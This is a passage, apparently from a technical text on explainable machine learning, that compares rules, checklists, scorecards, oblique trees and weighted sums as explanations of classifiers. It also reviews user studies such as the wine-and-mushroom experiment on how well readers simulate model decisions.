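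The centred box is small, but two of its four limits are unnecessary, because no applicant should be refused a loan for having savings above 0.96 or debt below 0.92. Without those limits the rule is "savings above 0.94 and debt below 0.94", which is still never wrong and covers 5.6% of all applicants, compared with 6.5% for the widest rule. The improvement is larger for the applicant with savings of 0.52 and debt of 0.51, where removing the unnecessary limits gives "savings above 0.515 and debt below 0.515", which covers 25% of all applicants. The one-in-4,000 box was tiny only because the algorithm doesn't let rules overlap. Fung and colleagues mention overlapping rules as a possible extension, and these seem clearly better for explaining single decisions.

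Overlap doesn't help when many features have similar weights. For a case close to the centre of the ten-feature cube, the rule would still cover only about 0.1% of all cases. Anchors has the same difficulty near a boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whose predicted chance of earning more than $50,000 was 57%. The rule for this prediction needed nine conditions on a record with 12 features. They concede that a weighted sum may be the better explanation here, though readers may apply it too widely.

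Two nearly identical applicants can also receive quite different rules. An applicant with savings of 0.51 and debt of 0.10 falls under the first loan rule, which allows debt up to 0.5. An applicant with savings of 0.49 and the same debt falls under a rule that allows debt only up to 0.25. Both rules are correct, but the second applicant might conclude that the small difference in savings halved the permitted debt, when the model's actual limit only fell from 0.51 to 0.49. Changing each feature slightly and regenerating the explanation exposes such jumps.

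Rules built around the case avoid this problem. The thresholds on both features would be 0.305 for one applicant and 0.295 for the other, so a small change in savings produces a small change in the rule. However, the shortest line to the boundary depends on the units. For an applicant with savings of 0.8 and debt of 0.3, it gives thresholds of 0.55. If the lender recorded debt on a scale from 0 to 10, the thresholds would be about 0.305 on the original scale, although the model's decisions would be the same. The lender therefore has to fix the scales before generating rules and use the same ones for everybody.

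Anchors can produce contradictory rules, because each rule may be wrong for 5% of the cases it covers. The mirror image of the 35% rule is "if savings are below 0.59 and debt is above 0.41, refuse", which has the same precision. About 3% of all applicants, including one with savings of 0.50 and debt of 0.45, meet the conditions of both rules. Ribeiro and colleagues expect such conflicts to be rare and recommend alerting the user, investigating further and perhaps raising the precision target. In the loan model, a target of 100% would remove the conflict but reduce the coverage of each rule from 35% to 25%.

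## Formats between a rule and a weighted sum

Plain rules need ten lines to express "at least 3 of 5 criteria" because each line can only join conditions with "and". Other formats let the reader count conditions, add up points or compare a short sum. These formats keep some of the trade-off between features without giving the reader a list of bare weights.

### At-least-k rules and checklists

An at-least-k rule applies when at least k of the conditions on a list hold. In medicine, such a rule is usually called a checklist. The reader counts the conditions that hold, without multiplying, and can stop once the count reaches k or too many conditions have failed for it to reach k.

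*Learning predictive checklists from continuous medical data* (2022) defines a checklist as a linear classifier whose weights are all 0 or 1. A checklist can reproduce a linear model's boundary exactly if the features are yes-or-no and the model weighs them equally. It loses accuracy when the weights differ. Suppose a steady job is worth 2 points, four other criteria are worth 1 each, and approval takes 3 points. The checklist "at least 3 of 5" wrongly refuses everyone who has a steady job and meets exactly one other criterion, which is 4 of the 32 possible combinations. Numerical features reduce accuracy further, because someone who narrowly misses a threshold gets no more credit than someone who misses it by a lot.

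Rosenberg and colleagues put at-least-k rules inside larger formulas, which can also use "at most k", "exactly k", "and" and "or". They measure a formula's size by counting its conditions and operators. "At least 3 of 5" has five conditions and one operator, so its size is 6, compared with 19 splits for the tree and 29 terms for the standard rule format they tested. They repeated the comparison for "at most 3" and "exactly 3" with lists of different lengths, and trees were the largest and their formulas by far the smallest. Five other ways of encoding the standard rules made them longer.

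Each extra condition adds 1 to the size of the formula. "At least 3 of 10" has a size of 11, while a decision tree needs at least 164 splits to express the same rule. But this measure adds the same amount for "at least 3" as for "and", although counting to three is probably harder than noticing that one condition has failed.

Rosenberg and colleagues' program starts with a random formula and repeatedly makes small changes, such as swapping a condition or replacing "and" with "at least 2". It keeps changes that improve a combined score for accuracy and brevity. Early on, it also accepts many that make the score worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a formula that no small change would improve. Numerical features have to be converted into yes-or-no conditions beforehand.

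A model can also combine several checklists. In *Interpretable Classification Rules in Relaxed Logical Form*, Ghosh, Malioutov and Meel classify a tumour as malignant if it meets at least two of the three conditions in either of these lists:

- smoothness of at least 0.089, a standard error of area of at least 53.78, largest radius of at least 18.225
- perimeter from 98.76 to 114.8, largest smoothness of at least 0.136, largest perimeter from 105.95 to 117.45

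Written as plain rules, this would take six rules with two conditions each.

Such lists take more work to check than ordinary rules of the same length, because the reader usually can't stop as early. If each condition holds half the time, checking "all five" takes 1.9 comparisons on average before the answer is certain, while checking "at least 3 of 5" takes 4.1. The reader also has to remember the count. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the two formats are about equally easy to read, since in both cases the reader counts the true conditions and compares the count with a number, but their argument doesn't account for stopping early.

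*Classification Rules in Relaxed Logical Form* tests a later version of the method on ten datasets. For five of them, the table compares this version with decision lists and with standard rules, in which each line lists alternatives and every line must hold. Size is the number of conditions, and all figures are medians over five test runs.

| Dataset | Standard rules: accuracy | Size | Combined checklists: accuracy | Size | Decision list: accuracy | Size |
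|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 72.1% | 13 | 77.7% | 4.5 | 78.7% | 7 |
| Breast cancer | 93.9% | 7 | 94.7% | 34.5 | 95.2% | 7.5 |
| Census income | 82.1% | 23 | 84.9% | 18 | 84.3% | 94 |
| Twitter | 94.2% | 57 | 95.2% | 12 | 95.7% | 179.5 |
| Skin colour | 98.9% | 201 | 95.1% | 29 | 98.3% | 725 |

Of the ten datasets, the checklists were more accurate than the standard rules on nine and shorter on six. Their main advantage over the decision lists is length, since they were shorter on eight datasets but more accurate on only three. They had no length advantage on the breast cancer data. The checklists also take longer to learn, at about 17 minutes on the census data compared with 12 seconds for the standard rules.

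*Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists* (2021) presents a method that searches for the most accurate checklist. It breaks ties by choosing the list with fewer items, then the one that requires fewer ticks. Users can add requirements, for example that a list with an item about coughing must also have one about fever.

### From weights to points

A scorecard extends a checklist by making some criteria worth more points than others. In the earlier example, a scorecard that gives 2 points for a steady job and 1 point for each of the other criteria matches the model exactly.

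Turning an ordinary weighted sum into a card usually takes two approximations. One is rounding the weights. The three-feature loan model has weights of 0.4 for savings, −0.7 for debt and 0.3 for income. Dividing them by 0.35 and rounding gives 1, −2 and 1, and the rounded model agrees with the original for 97.6% of applicants. Dividing by 0.7 instead gives 1, −1 and 0. This version ignores income and agrees for only 85.7%. Agreement can depend heavily on the divisor, so it is worth trying several.

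The other approximation is cutting numerical features into bands. For the two-feature loan model, a card could give one point for each of these nine conditions and approve anyone with at least 5 points:

- savings above 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8
- debt below 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9

An applicant with savings of 0.9 and debt of 0.6 gets 4 points for savings and 2 for debt, and is approved. An applicant with savings of 0.95 and debt of 0.93 gets 4 points and is refused, although the model approves the loan. The card gives the same answers as the best ten-leaf tree, so it agrees with the model for 95% of applicants.

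With two features, the card is no shorter than the tree, which has nine splits. The difference appears when the lender adds features. The table uses the earlier models that compare debt with the average of the other features, and each card gives the same answers as the tree beside it.

| Features | Error | Leaves in the tree | Conditions on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 5% | 32 | 13 |
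| 4 | 5% | 54 | 13 |
| 2 | 1% | 50 | 49 |
| 3 | 1% | 578 | 65 |
| 4 | 1% | 5,488 | 79 |

The tree needs a separate debt threshold for each combination of the other features' bands. The card gives each feature its own points and adds them, so its length grows roughly in proportion to the number of bands. This fits the much smaller size limit that Moshkovitz and colleagues proved for scorecards.

The card can list the bands of each feature with their points, so the reader looks up three numbers and adds them instead of checking 65 conditions one at a time. But such a card has 68 bands, and a lender who needs 99% fidelity might do better to print the three weights and provide a calculator.

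### A credit card worked through

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, learned this card from the records of 150,000 borrowers. It predicts whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |
| Share of the credit limit in use | 1 for each 10%, up to 15 |
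| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | 1 |
| At least one property loan | −1 |
| Any earlier late payment | 9 |

A second table converts the total into a risk. The risk is 2.8% for totals up to 9, 14.0% for 10 to 14, and 26.8% for 15 to 17, and it rises to 90.0% for 25 or more.

A 45-year-old who is using 60% of the credit limit and has nine credit lines, a mortgage and one earlier late payment scores 6 + 1 − 1 + 9 = 15 points, which gives a predicted risk of 26.8%. A lender who accepts risks of up to 10% would flag this borrower, because the cut-off falls at 10 points. The card also makes it easy to work out what would change the decision. The borrower would need to lose 6 points, which means using less than 5% of the limit, since the card rounds that share to the nearest tenth.

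The scorecard also shows trade-offs, such as one late payment counting as much as using an extra 90% of the credit limit. Plain rules would hide this trade-off, and it would take 16 of them to describe when the scorecard reaches 10 points.

The card's thresholds discard detail. Borrowers aged 51 and 52 differ by 2 points, while those aged 52 and 80 get the same points for age. One late payment counts the same as ten. Moving from 9 to 10 points multiplies the stated risk by five. The line on credit use is a term in the weighted sum rather than a condition, with a weight chosen to make the multiplication easy.

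### How programs learn scorecards

Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed two influential methods, SLIM (2016) and RiskSLIM (2019), that choose whole-number points directly instead of rounding afterwards. Chi and Birbil describe SLIM as minimising the number of wrong answers, so it produces only a yes or no. RiskSLIM minimises a penalty on wrong probabilities, so its totals can be converted into risks. Both search exhaustively for the best combination of small whole numbers, which is slow on large problems. FasterRisk (2022) is faster because it uses an approximate search.

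Chi and Birbil's program instead maximises net benefit, which rewards each correct flag and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. For a lender with a 10% cut-off, the penalty is one ninth of the reward. The program averages net benefit over several cut-offs, so the scorecard doesn't depend on one lender's policy. For their credit scorecard, however, Chi and Birbil fixed the thresholds for age and open credit lines before the program assigned any points.

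Choosing thresholds before points can reduce accuracy, because the best threshold may depend on the points. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio that chooses both together.

In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) build a card one condition at a time. Each round adds the single-threshold condition that best corrects the remaining errors, and the program merges repeated conditions. On four yes-or-no prediction tasks, their cards averaged 17.0 conditions, compared with 41.4 for AutoScore, an established method that cuts every feature into bands and then fits a regression. They predicted slightly better too. The cards can also represent effects that rise and then fall, which a single weight cannot do.

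Their points are not whole numbers, though. On a card for heart failure, smoking adds 1.1 points and being male adds 0.4. Multiplying everything by ten would remove the decimals without changing any prediction, but the reader would then have to add numbers such as 11 and 4.

In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) went back to one point per item, arguing that adding terms such as +5 and −3 under time pressure makes mistakes more likely. In their method, a language model proposes conditions, and an ordinary program checks them against patient data and discards weak or redundant ones. Another agent then assembles a short list from the rest.

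One of their checklists classifies a cystic fibrosis patient as at high risk of death if the patient meets at least two of four items. Two of the items use the same measurement of lung function, with thresholds of 50% and 30% of the predicted value. A patient at 28% meets both, so is classified as high-risk regardless of the other two items. Repeating a feature lets a checklist give it extra weight while still counting each item as one point.

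Their conditions can also compare two features by a ratio or a difference. For example, an item could be "savings minus debt above 0", which is the entire loan model. On eight hospital prediction tasks, their lists ranked patients almost as well as logistic regression and better on average than RiskSLIM or FasterRisk. Some of the advantage over RiskSLIM and FasterRisk may come from the richer conditions, since those older methods were limited to a fixed set of features.

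### Oblique splits

An oblique split is a weighted sum, so the reader has to compute one at every split on the path. An oblique tree therefore offers nothing new for a classifier that is already linear. It is more useful when a model weights features differently in different groups, for example if income counts only for applicants with large debts.

He tested how much smaller oblique trees can be than axis-parallel ones. For each of 50 random oblique trees with three splits, he generated 100 training cases with two features. His program recovered trees with three splits and an average accuracy of 94.9% on new cases. The best axis-parallel trees of depth 3 had about seven splits and an accuracy of 85.3%. This is the most favourable possible test for oblique trees, because an oblique tree generated the correct answers in every dataset.

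He also compared the two kinds on 30 real datasets, and by his count the oblique trees were the most accurate on 23. The table shows test accuracy for four of the datasets, comparing trees with three oblique splits to trees with at most three axis-parallel splits. For each oblique split, the last column counts one weight per feature and one threshold.

| Dataset | Features | Oblique | Axis-parallel | Numbers in the oblique tree |
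|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 4 | 94.6% | 66.9% | 15 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 19 | 76.4% | 63.5% | 60 |
| User knowledge | 5 | 68.2% | 76.1% | 18 |
| Waveform | 21 | 65.8% | 68.5% | 66 |

The gain on the balance data is large, as it was in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, and 15 numbers are still manageable. The retinopathy tree is also much more accurate than the model it was compared with, but few people would call three sums of 19 terms a simple explanation.

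Oblique trees are also hard to learn. He draws each candidate split through as many data points as there are features, and the number of possible combinations grows so quickly that an exact search is infeasible for most datasets. The results above come from shortcuts that may miss the best tree. A split drawn this way also generally uses every feature, so someone who needs a readable tree should limit the number of features per split.

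### Turning an oblique rule into ranges

*Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) introduced ILLUME, a method that ends with a separate range for each feature. A neural network first assigns each case its own set of weights, which combine the original features into a few new ones. During training, a penalty discourages the network from giving similar cases very different weights. The method then fits an ordinary decision tree to the new features. Every path through the tree is an oblique rule about the original features, because each new feature is a weighted sum of them.

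To make the rule readable, ILLUME takes one feature at a time, holds the others fixed, and calculates how far that feature can change before the case no longer meets a condition. If a feature appears in several conditions, the tightest limit applies.

An applicant with savings of 0.8 and debt of 0.3 meets the oblique rule "savings minus debt above 0" by a margin of 0.5. The rule would still hold if savings fell or debt rose by less than 0.5 while the other stayed the same. The resulting ranges are "savings above 0.3 and debt below 0.8".

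Each range is correct when only that feature changes, which answers a question applicants often have. But the ranges are wrong when read together as an ordinary rule. Someone with savings of 0.4 and debt of 0.7 satisfies both, but the model refuses the loan. Over the whole square, the rule has a precision of only 78%. The rule counts the same 0.5 margin twice, and with ten features it would count it ten times.

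A simple repair is to share the spare amount among the features. Giving 0.25 to each produces the rule "savings above 0.55 and debt below 0.55", which is never wrong but covers fewer people. If ILLUME's ranges stay as they are, they should come with a note that each one holds only if the other features don't change. ILLUME's weights are also specific to one case, so a wide range may include cases where the network would have used different weights.

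On 18 real datasets, Piaggesi and colleagues found that ILLUME's ranges changed less between similar cases than rules from Anchors did. Differences between its explanations also correlated more strongly with differences in the model's outputs, at 0.66 on average against 0.60. Neither measure shows whether all cases inside the ranges get the same answer, which is where the conversion can fail.

### Matching the format to the situation

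| Situation | Format | Reader's work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, well away from the boundary | Single rule | Two or three comparisons | Leaves out most other cases |
| A small tree already reaches the required fidelity | Tree or rule set | Follow one path | Thresholds may mislead people who want to change the answer |
| Yes-or-no features with similar weights | At-least-k rule | Tick and count | A near miss counts as a complete miss |
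| Unequal weights, and people work out the answer by hand | Scorecard | Look up points and add | Sudden jumps between bands |
| Trade-offs that differ between groups | Oblique tree with few features per split | One weighted sum per split | The arithmetic returns at every step |
| Someone asks how far one feature could move | Ranges around the case | One comparison | Fails if several features move together |
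| Exact answers matter and a computer does the arithmetic | Weighted sum | Read the weights and contributions | Hard to apply without help |

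## Testing rules and weights on ordinary readers

Counting comparisons and additions roughly estimates how much work each format takes, but not how often readers reach the right answer. Researchers mostly measure readers' accuracy with two tests. In forward simulation, a reader sees a new case, such as an applicant with savings of 0.6 and debt of 0.4, and predicts the model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, the reader changes a case so that the model's answer changes, for example by raising a refused applicant's savings until the lender approves the loan.

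Some studies use the second name for an easier task, in which the researcher changes the case and the reader only predicts the new answer. If half of the changes flip the answer, readers who guess will be right about 50% of the time. That baseline doesn't apply when readers choose the change themselves, so a score of 40% on that task may be much better than guessing.

An explanation can do well on one test and badly on the other, since a rule that determines the decision for everyone it covers may not show a refused applicant how small a change would get them approved.

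### Why ratings of clarity are not enough

Asking people whether an explanation is clear is much easier than testing whether they understand it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, checked whether people's ratings of explanations predict their understanding. Students rated explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed why the system had reached its answer, then predicted its answer for an altered version of the same case. With data about people's incomes, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points, so ratings and accuracy may be unrelated. A display that combined four kinds of explanation had one of the highest average ratings on these data, 5.1, but improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

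Ribeiro and colleagues polled the 26 students who tried their Anchors rules and LIME's weighted sums, and 21 preferred the rules. When asked which format would make them more precise, 24 chose the rules, and they were mostly right. The other two chose LIME but were more precise with the rules. Preferences are sometimes right, but a poll can't distinguish the people who are right from those who are wrong. It has the same weakness as the crowdworkers' preferences for longer rules, because people can like an explanation without having to apply it.

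### Wine and mushrooms

The most direct comparison of rules and weights is the experiment by Rawshan and colleagues on 340 online volunteers with a median age of 36. It used the network that graded wines and another that separated edible from poisonous mushrooms, each working from six features. The volunteers saw the answers only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so knowing about wine or mushrooms was little help.

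Each volunteer saw a decision tree, a set of weights, or a mixture that switched between the two at random. The trees had a depth of two or three, and the sets of weights had three or six non-zero weights. Beside each weight, the screen showed the feature's value and a bar indicating whether it was high or low. It didn't show the products of the weights and values or their total, so volunteers had to do the arithmetic or find a way to avoid it.

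The volunteers first made 40 predictions and saw the network's answer after each one. They then tried 40 times to change the network's answer by adjusting one feature as little as possible, without learning whether they had succeeded. In both sessions, they saw the explanation for only some of the cases.

Rawshan and colleagues reported only differences with a p-value below 0.005. Three of these were between rules and weights.

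| Task | Data | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict, explanation hidden | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the answer | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Each explanation had a fidelity of 90% on the chosen cases, so a reader who followed either one perfectly would have scored 90% on the predictions. If readers' mistakes were unrelated to the explanation's errors, a score of 78.7% with the tree means they applied it correctly about 86% of the time, and a score of 65.6% with the weights means they applied them correctly about 70% of the time.

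Hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference on either dataset. The size of the explanation had no significant effect either.

Rawshan and colleagues suggest two reasons why rules did so well on mushrooms. The features are less linearly related to the answer in the mushroom data than in the wine data, which suits a tree. The larger mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, so its size may explain part of its advantage.

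### How readers used the explanations

Before the main experiment, 24 university students thought aloud while using both formats. Rawshan and colleagues sorted what they did into seven strategies.

| Task | Format | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Weights | Multiplies and adds roughly, ignoring small contributions |
| Predict | Weights | Remembers which way each feature pushes and judges from how high the values look |
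| Predict | Rules | Follows the tree from the top, one threshold at a time |
| Change the answer | Weights | Works out how far the total is from 0 and divides by one weight |
| Change the answer | Weights | Moves an influential feature until the answer feels different |
| Change the answer | Rules | Moves one value across a threshold, usually at the top or bottom of the path |
| Change the answer | Either | Repeats a change from an earlier case |

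Many readers didn't calculate the weighted sum. One student checked whether the vinegar taint and acidity readings were low and the alcohol high, and if so, concluded that the total would be positive. This takes no multiplication, and readers get better at it with practice because each revealed answer helps them adjust how much a feature seems to matter. Another student tried to calculate the sum but found it too hard to judge when it was close to 0.

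Rawshan and colleagues estimated how well each strategy worked by building a computer model of a reader who has an imperfect memory and picks strategies by weighing accuracy against time. They fitted the model to each volunteer's answers. For predictions, the model's average accuracy in each condition was typically within about two percentage points of the volunteers'. The figures below are the model's estimates, so they are less direct evidence than the test scores.

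| Data | Strategy for predicting | Explanation visible | Explanation hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Follow the tree | 72.1% | 65.5% |
| Wine | Judge by direction | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| Wine | Rough arithmetic | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| Mushrooms | Follow the tree | 74.6% | 63.2% |
| Mushrooms | Judge by direction | 49.4% | 56.1% |
| Mushrooms | Rough arithmetic | 64.6% | 60.9% |

On wine, rough arithmetic was no better than chance, while judging by direction was slightly more accurate than following the tree. On mushrooms, judging by direction was close to useless. A set of weights can therefore help readers who never add them up, but only where a general sense of which features count for or against a prediction is a good guide to the model.

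In the model, following the tree took about 9 seconds per case, and either way of using weights took about 11. Simulated readers who had both formats mostly chose the tree, even on the wine data, where it was slightly less accurate.

### Why trees are harder to remember

A reader who memorises three weights stores three numbers, each attached to a feature. In the memory model, each split in a tree takes four items (a feature, a threshold and two branches) and each leaf takes one (an answer), so a tree with four leaves takes 16. The larger explanations are six weights and a full tree of depth 3, which takes 36 items.

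The items in a tree also depend on each other. A reader who forgets the first threshold may take the wrong branch, and then remembering the later ones correctly doesn't help. With a linear model, a reader who forgets one of six weights can usually still get the right answer from the other five.

Trees that approximate a trade-off add a further difficulty, because they tend to test the same feature more than once. An analyst can recognize the trade-off from this repetition, but ordinary readers may mix up the two similar numbers. One student recalled a path that compared alcohol with 11, then checked vinegar taint, then compared alcohol with 9.8. Another remembered a threshold of 0.56 where the tree used 0.72.

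### Changing the answer

Even with weights, volunteers managed to change the wine network's answer less than half the time, partly because it is hard to reason backwards from the answer. According to the computer model, readers with a tree gave up on reasoning backwards in about 43% of cases and repeated an earlier change, which was the least successful strategy.

But the 17-point gap between the formats on wine may be due more to the tree than to readers. Rawshan and colleagues held fidelity at 90% for the cases they chose but not for the new cases that readers created, where the computer model's estimates suggest it dropped sharply. When simulated readers moved a value across a threshold in the visible wine tree, they changed the tree's answer 61% of the time but the network's answer only 33% of the time. When they worked backwards from the weights, the figures were 57% and 47%.

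This is what happened to the loan applicant who raised savings to 0.55 by following a four-leaf tree and was refused again. The instruction to change the feature as little as possible makes the problem worse by encouraging readers to stop just past a threshold that may be in the wrong place. Simulated readers succeeded more often when they went further past the threshold.

### How far the results reach

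Another 300 people, 47% of the 640 who tried, failed the comprehension questions and did not take part. The scores therefore come only from people who had shown that they could read the display, but a lender writing to all of its applicants can't exclude those who couldn't.

The tutorials may also have favoured weights. The tutorial for weights suggested concentrating on features that usually contribute a lot and checking whether their bars are very long or short, which is close to the strategy that worked so well on wine. The tutorial for trees explained how to follow a path but offered no comparable tip for remembering one.

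The finding that size made no difference applies only to small trees, since the largest had at most eight leaves. A tree needs 50 leaves to reproduce the two-feature loan model with 1% error. The study also used only two datasets, wine and mushrooms, so the effect of the boundary's shape can't be separated from the effects of their other differences.

### Earlier studies that disagreed

The first modern comparison favoured rules. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a course in machine learning. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions, then saw one explanation and later a second. After each round they predicted the model's answers for ten new cases, choosing "I don't know" unless they were very confident.

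The table shows the results for income and re-arrest. The last column gives accuracy calculated as if readers had answered the skipped cases and got half of them right.

| Data | Explanations seen | Format | Correct when answering | Cases answered | Seconds per case | Correct with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 66% |
| Income | 1 | Rules | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 72% |
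| Income | 2 | LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 81% |
| Income | 2 | Rules | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 73% |
| Re-arrest | 1 | LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 | 77% |
| Re-arrest | 1 | Rules | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 | 62% |
| Re-arrest | 2 | LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 | 64% |
| Re-arrest | 2 | Rules | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 | 71% |

Readers given rules were faster than readers given weights in every comparison. They were usually right when they answered, and they recognised when a rule didn't apply, which is an advantage if a wrong prediction would be serious and the reader can ask for help. But they answered far fewer cases. With guesses filled in for the unanswered cases, rules did better in two of the four comparisons and weights did better in the other two.

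Hase and Bansal set out to remove this and other complications. Their test had four safeguards:

- Readers predicted answers for cases other than the ones explained, because an explanation often gives away its own case's answer.
- Readers first made the same predictions without explanations, which provided a baseline.
- The model was right on half of the cases and wrong on the other half, so that readers couldn't succeed by guessing the truth.
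- Readers had to answer every case.

The researchers tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's answers for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again, without being able to look back. In the counterfactual test, students saw the explanation of an original case and predicted the model's answer for an altered version of it.

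On the income data, LIME's weights raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8. Anchors rules raised it by 5.0 points, with a margin of 8.6, so their true effect could be zero. The gap between the two gains is about 6 points, and its margin of error would be roughly 12, so weights may not be better than rules. On film reviews, neither format had a clear effect.

One of the film reviews shows a weakness of rules in this kind of test. The model rated the review positive, and under the rule, the word "bittersweet" was enough for that rating. The altered review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and readers could not use it to predict the model's new rating. Rules of this type state only what is enough for an answer, so they do not cover cases where a condition is not met.

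A much larger study, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), favoured trees. It recruited 1,000 people online and analysed responses from the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, predicting each model's answer for one case and then for a slightly changed version of it.

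| Model | First case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The data were artificial, with two, three or five features, and simple enough for every type of model to classify the test cases perfectly. A linear boundary therefore separated the classes, and the weighted sum needed at most five weights. Slack and colleagues also rotated three of the four datasets, which normally makes an axis-parallel tree longer, but readers still did better with the trees.

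The way the study presented the weighted sum probably explains much of this. Readers filled in a worksheet, multiplying numbers such as −218 by 0.2, adding the products and then adding a constant. They then had to put the total into an exponential formula, which they were told a search engine could calculate, and check whether the result was above 0.5. The formula was unnecessary, because its result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above 0. For the tree, readers only had to follow a diagram.

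Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each prediction required. In one of their trees, a path with five splits took 17 operations and a path with ten took 32. Readers became less accurate on trees as the count rose. Accuracy showed no clear trend for logistic regression, but the counts there covered a much smaller range.

An older experiment had already found that layout matters. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared trees, ordinary rules, oblique rules and decision tables. A decision table sets out combinations of conditions in a grid. The four-leaf loan tree becomes:

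| | Debt below 0.25 | Debt from 0.25 to below 0.75 | Debt 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings above 0.5 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Savings 0.5 or less | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

Readers were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with any other format, and they voted tables the easiest to use. A table and a tree can hold the same information, so a poor result for a tree doesn't necessarily count against rules. In the loan table, the approvals form a staircase, which is harder to see in four separate paths. But the table grows quickly with more features, and six features with three bands each would fill 729 cells.

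### Disliked, but followed by fewer repeated mistakes

Readers can also learn from their mistakes, and a single test score doesn't capture that learning. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 people in a driving simulator. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and explained why with a sentence, a picture that highlighted parts of the scene, or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and participants could recognize these because the explanation cited an irrelevant factor, such as the weather.

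People ranked trees last and took the longest to read them. But they made fewer mistakes in a row with trees than with sentences or pictures. Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong. People who preferred a format didn't perform any better with it.

A follow-up experiment with 60 people compared ways of choosing which format to show. People approved of the system more at each junction when it followed their stated preferences than when it balanced those preferences against their performance, but they also accepted more wrong advice.

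This is only indirect evidence about rules and weights, because none of the formats was a numerical weighted sum, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and the drivers had to spot bad advice rather than predict a model's output. The results are still a reason to count repeated mistakes separately, since trees would have looked poor if judged only on speed and preference.

### Shape, task or size?

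The four studies that compared rules with weights differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Readers | How readers met the weights | Could skip cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 26 | Up to five LIME weights | Yes | Rules gave faster and usually safer answers, but fewer of them |
| Slack and colleagues | 930 | Arithmetic worksheet | No | Trees ahead |
| Hase and Bansal | 32 | Five LIME weights with their total | No | Clear gain only for weights, on tabular data |
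| Rawshan and colleagues | 340 | Three or six weights beside bars | No | Depends on the data and on whether the explanation is visible |

The shape of the boundary can't explain all of these results. Slack and colleagues used data that a linear boundary separated perfectly, which should have favoured weights, but trees did better. Ribeiro and colleagues and Hase and Bansal used the same income records but got different results. Shape probably matters most through its effect on fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model, as it seems to have done when volunteers tried to change the wine network's answer.

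The reader's task explains more of the difference. Following a visible tree takes only a few comparisons even when the whole tree is large, so trees do well when readers can see the diagram and need one answer, but worse when readers have to work from memory. Hase and Bansal's results show a similar pattern. In their forward test, where readers couldn't look back at the explanations, weights raised accuracy by 5.7 points and rules by 0.9. In their counterfactual test, where the explanation stayed on screen, weights raised accuracy by 5.3 points and rules by 5.7. None of these four gains is statistically significant, so they are weak evidence at most.

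The amount of arithmetic in the task seems just as important. Readers did badly with weights when they had to complete a worksheet and well when they could judge by eye from bars. A fair test should let readers use weights as they would in practice, which for most people means forming a rough impression or using a calculator.

The effect of size is the hardest to judge because hardly anyone has tested the sizes that matter. Accuracy fell on longer paths in Slack and colleagues' trees, and Huysmans and colleagues found that larger models had a similar effect on readers. The trees in the wine and mushroom experiment were too small to settle the question. No study here had people use both a 50-leaf tree and a two-weight sum that describe the same model, although that is often the choice when the boundary is linear.

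### Testing a format on your own readers

Published results depend so much on the task that a small test with the intended readers is worth more than another study's average.

1. Decide what readers will actually have to do. Applicants may need to know what would change a decision, while call-centre staff may need to predict decisions with the explanation on their desk. Test that task, and hide the explanation only if readers will have to work from memory.
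2. Prepare each format as well as possible. Round the weights, add bars or a calculator if readers will have them, and try a table as well as a tree.
3. Measure the fidelity of each explanation on realistic cases. If one format is less faithful at a readable size, leave that disadvantage in, because readers will face it too.
4. Assign readers to formats at random, and have everyone predict some answers without an explanation first.
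5. Use new cases, with equal numbers of each answer. Include some close to the boundary, and some that the model gets wrong if the true outcomes are known.
6. Require an answer to every case and ask separately how sure the reader is. This measures both overall accuracy and whether readers know when an explanation doesn't apply.
7. If readers have to change an answer, run the real model on every case they create. Checking the change against the surrogate would hide its errors.
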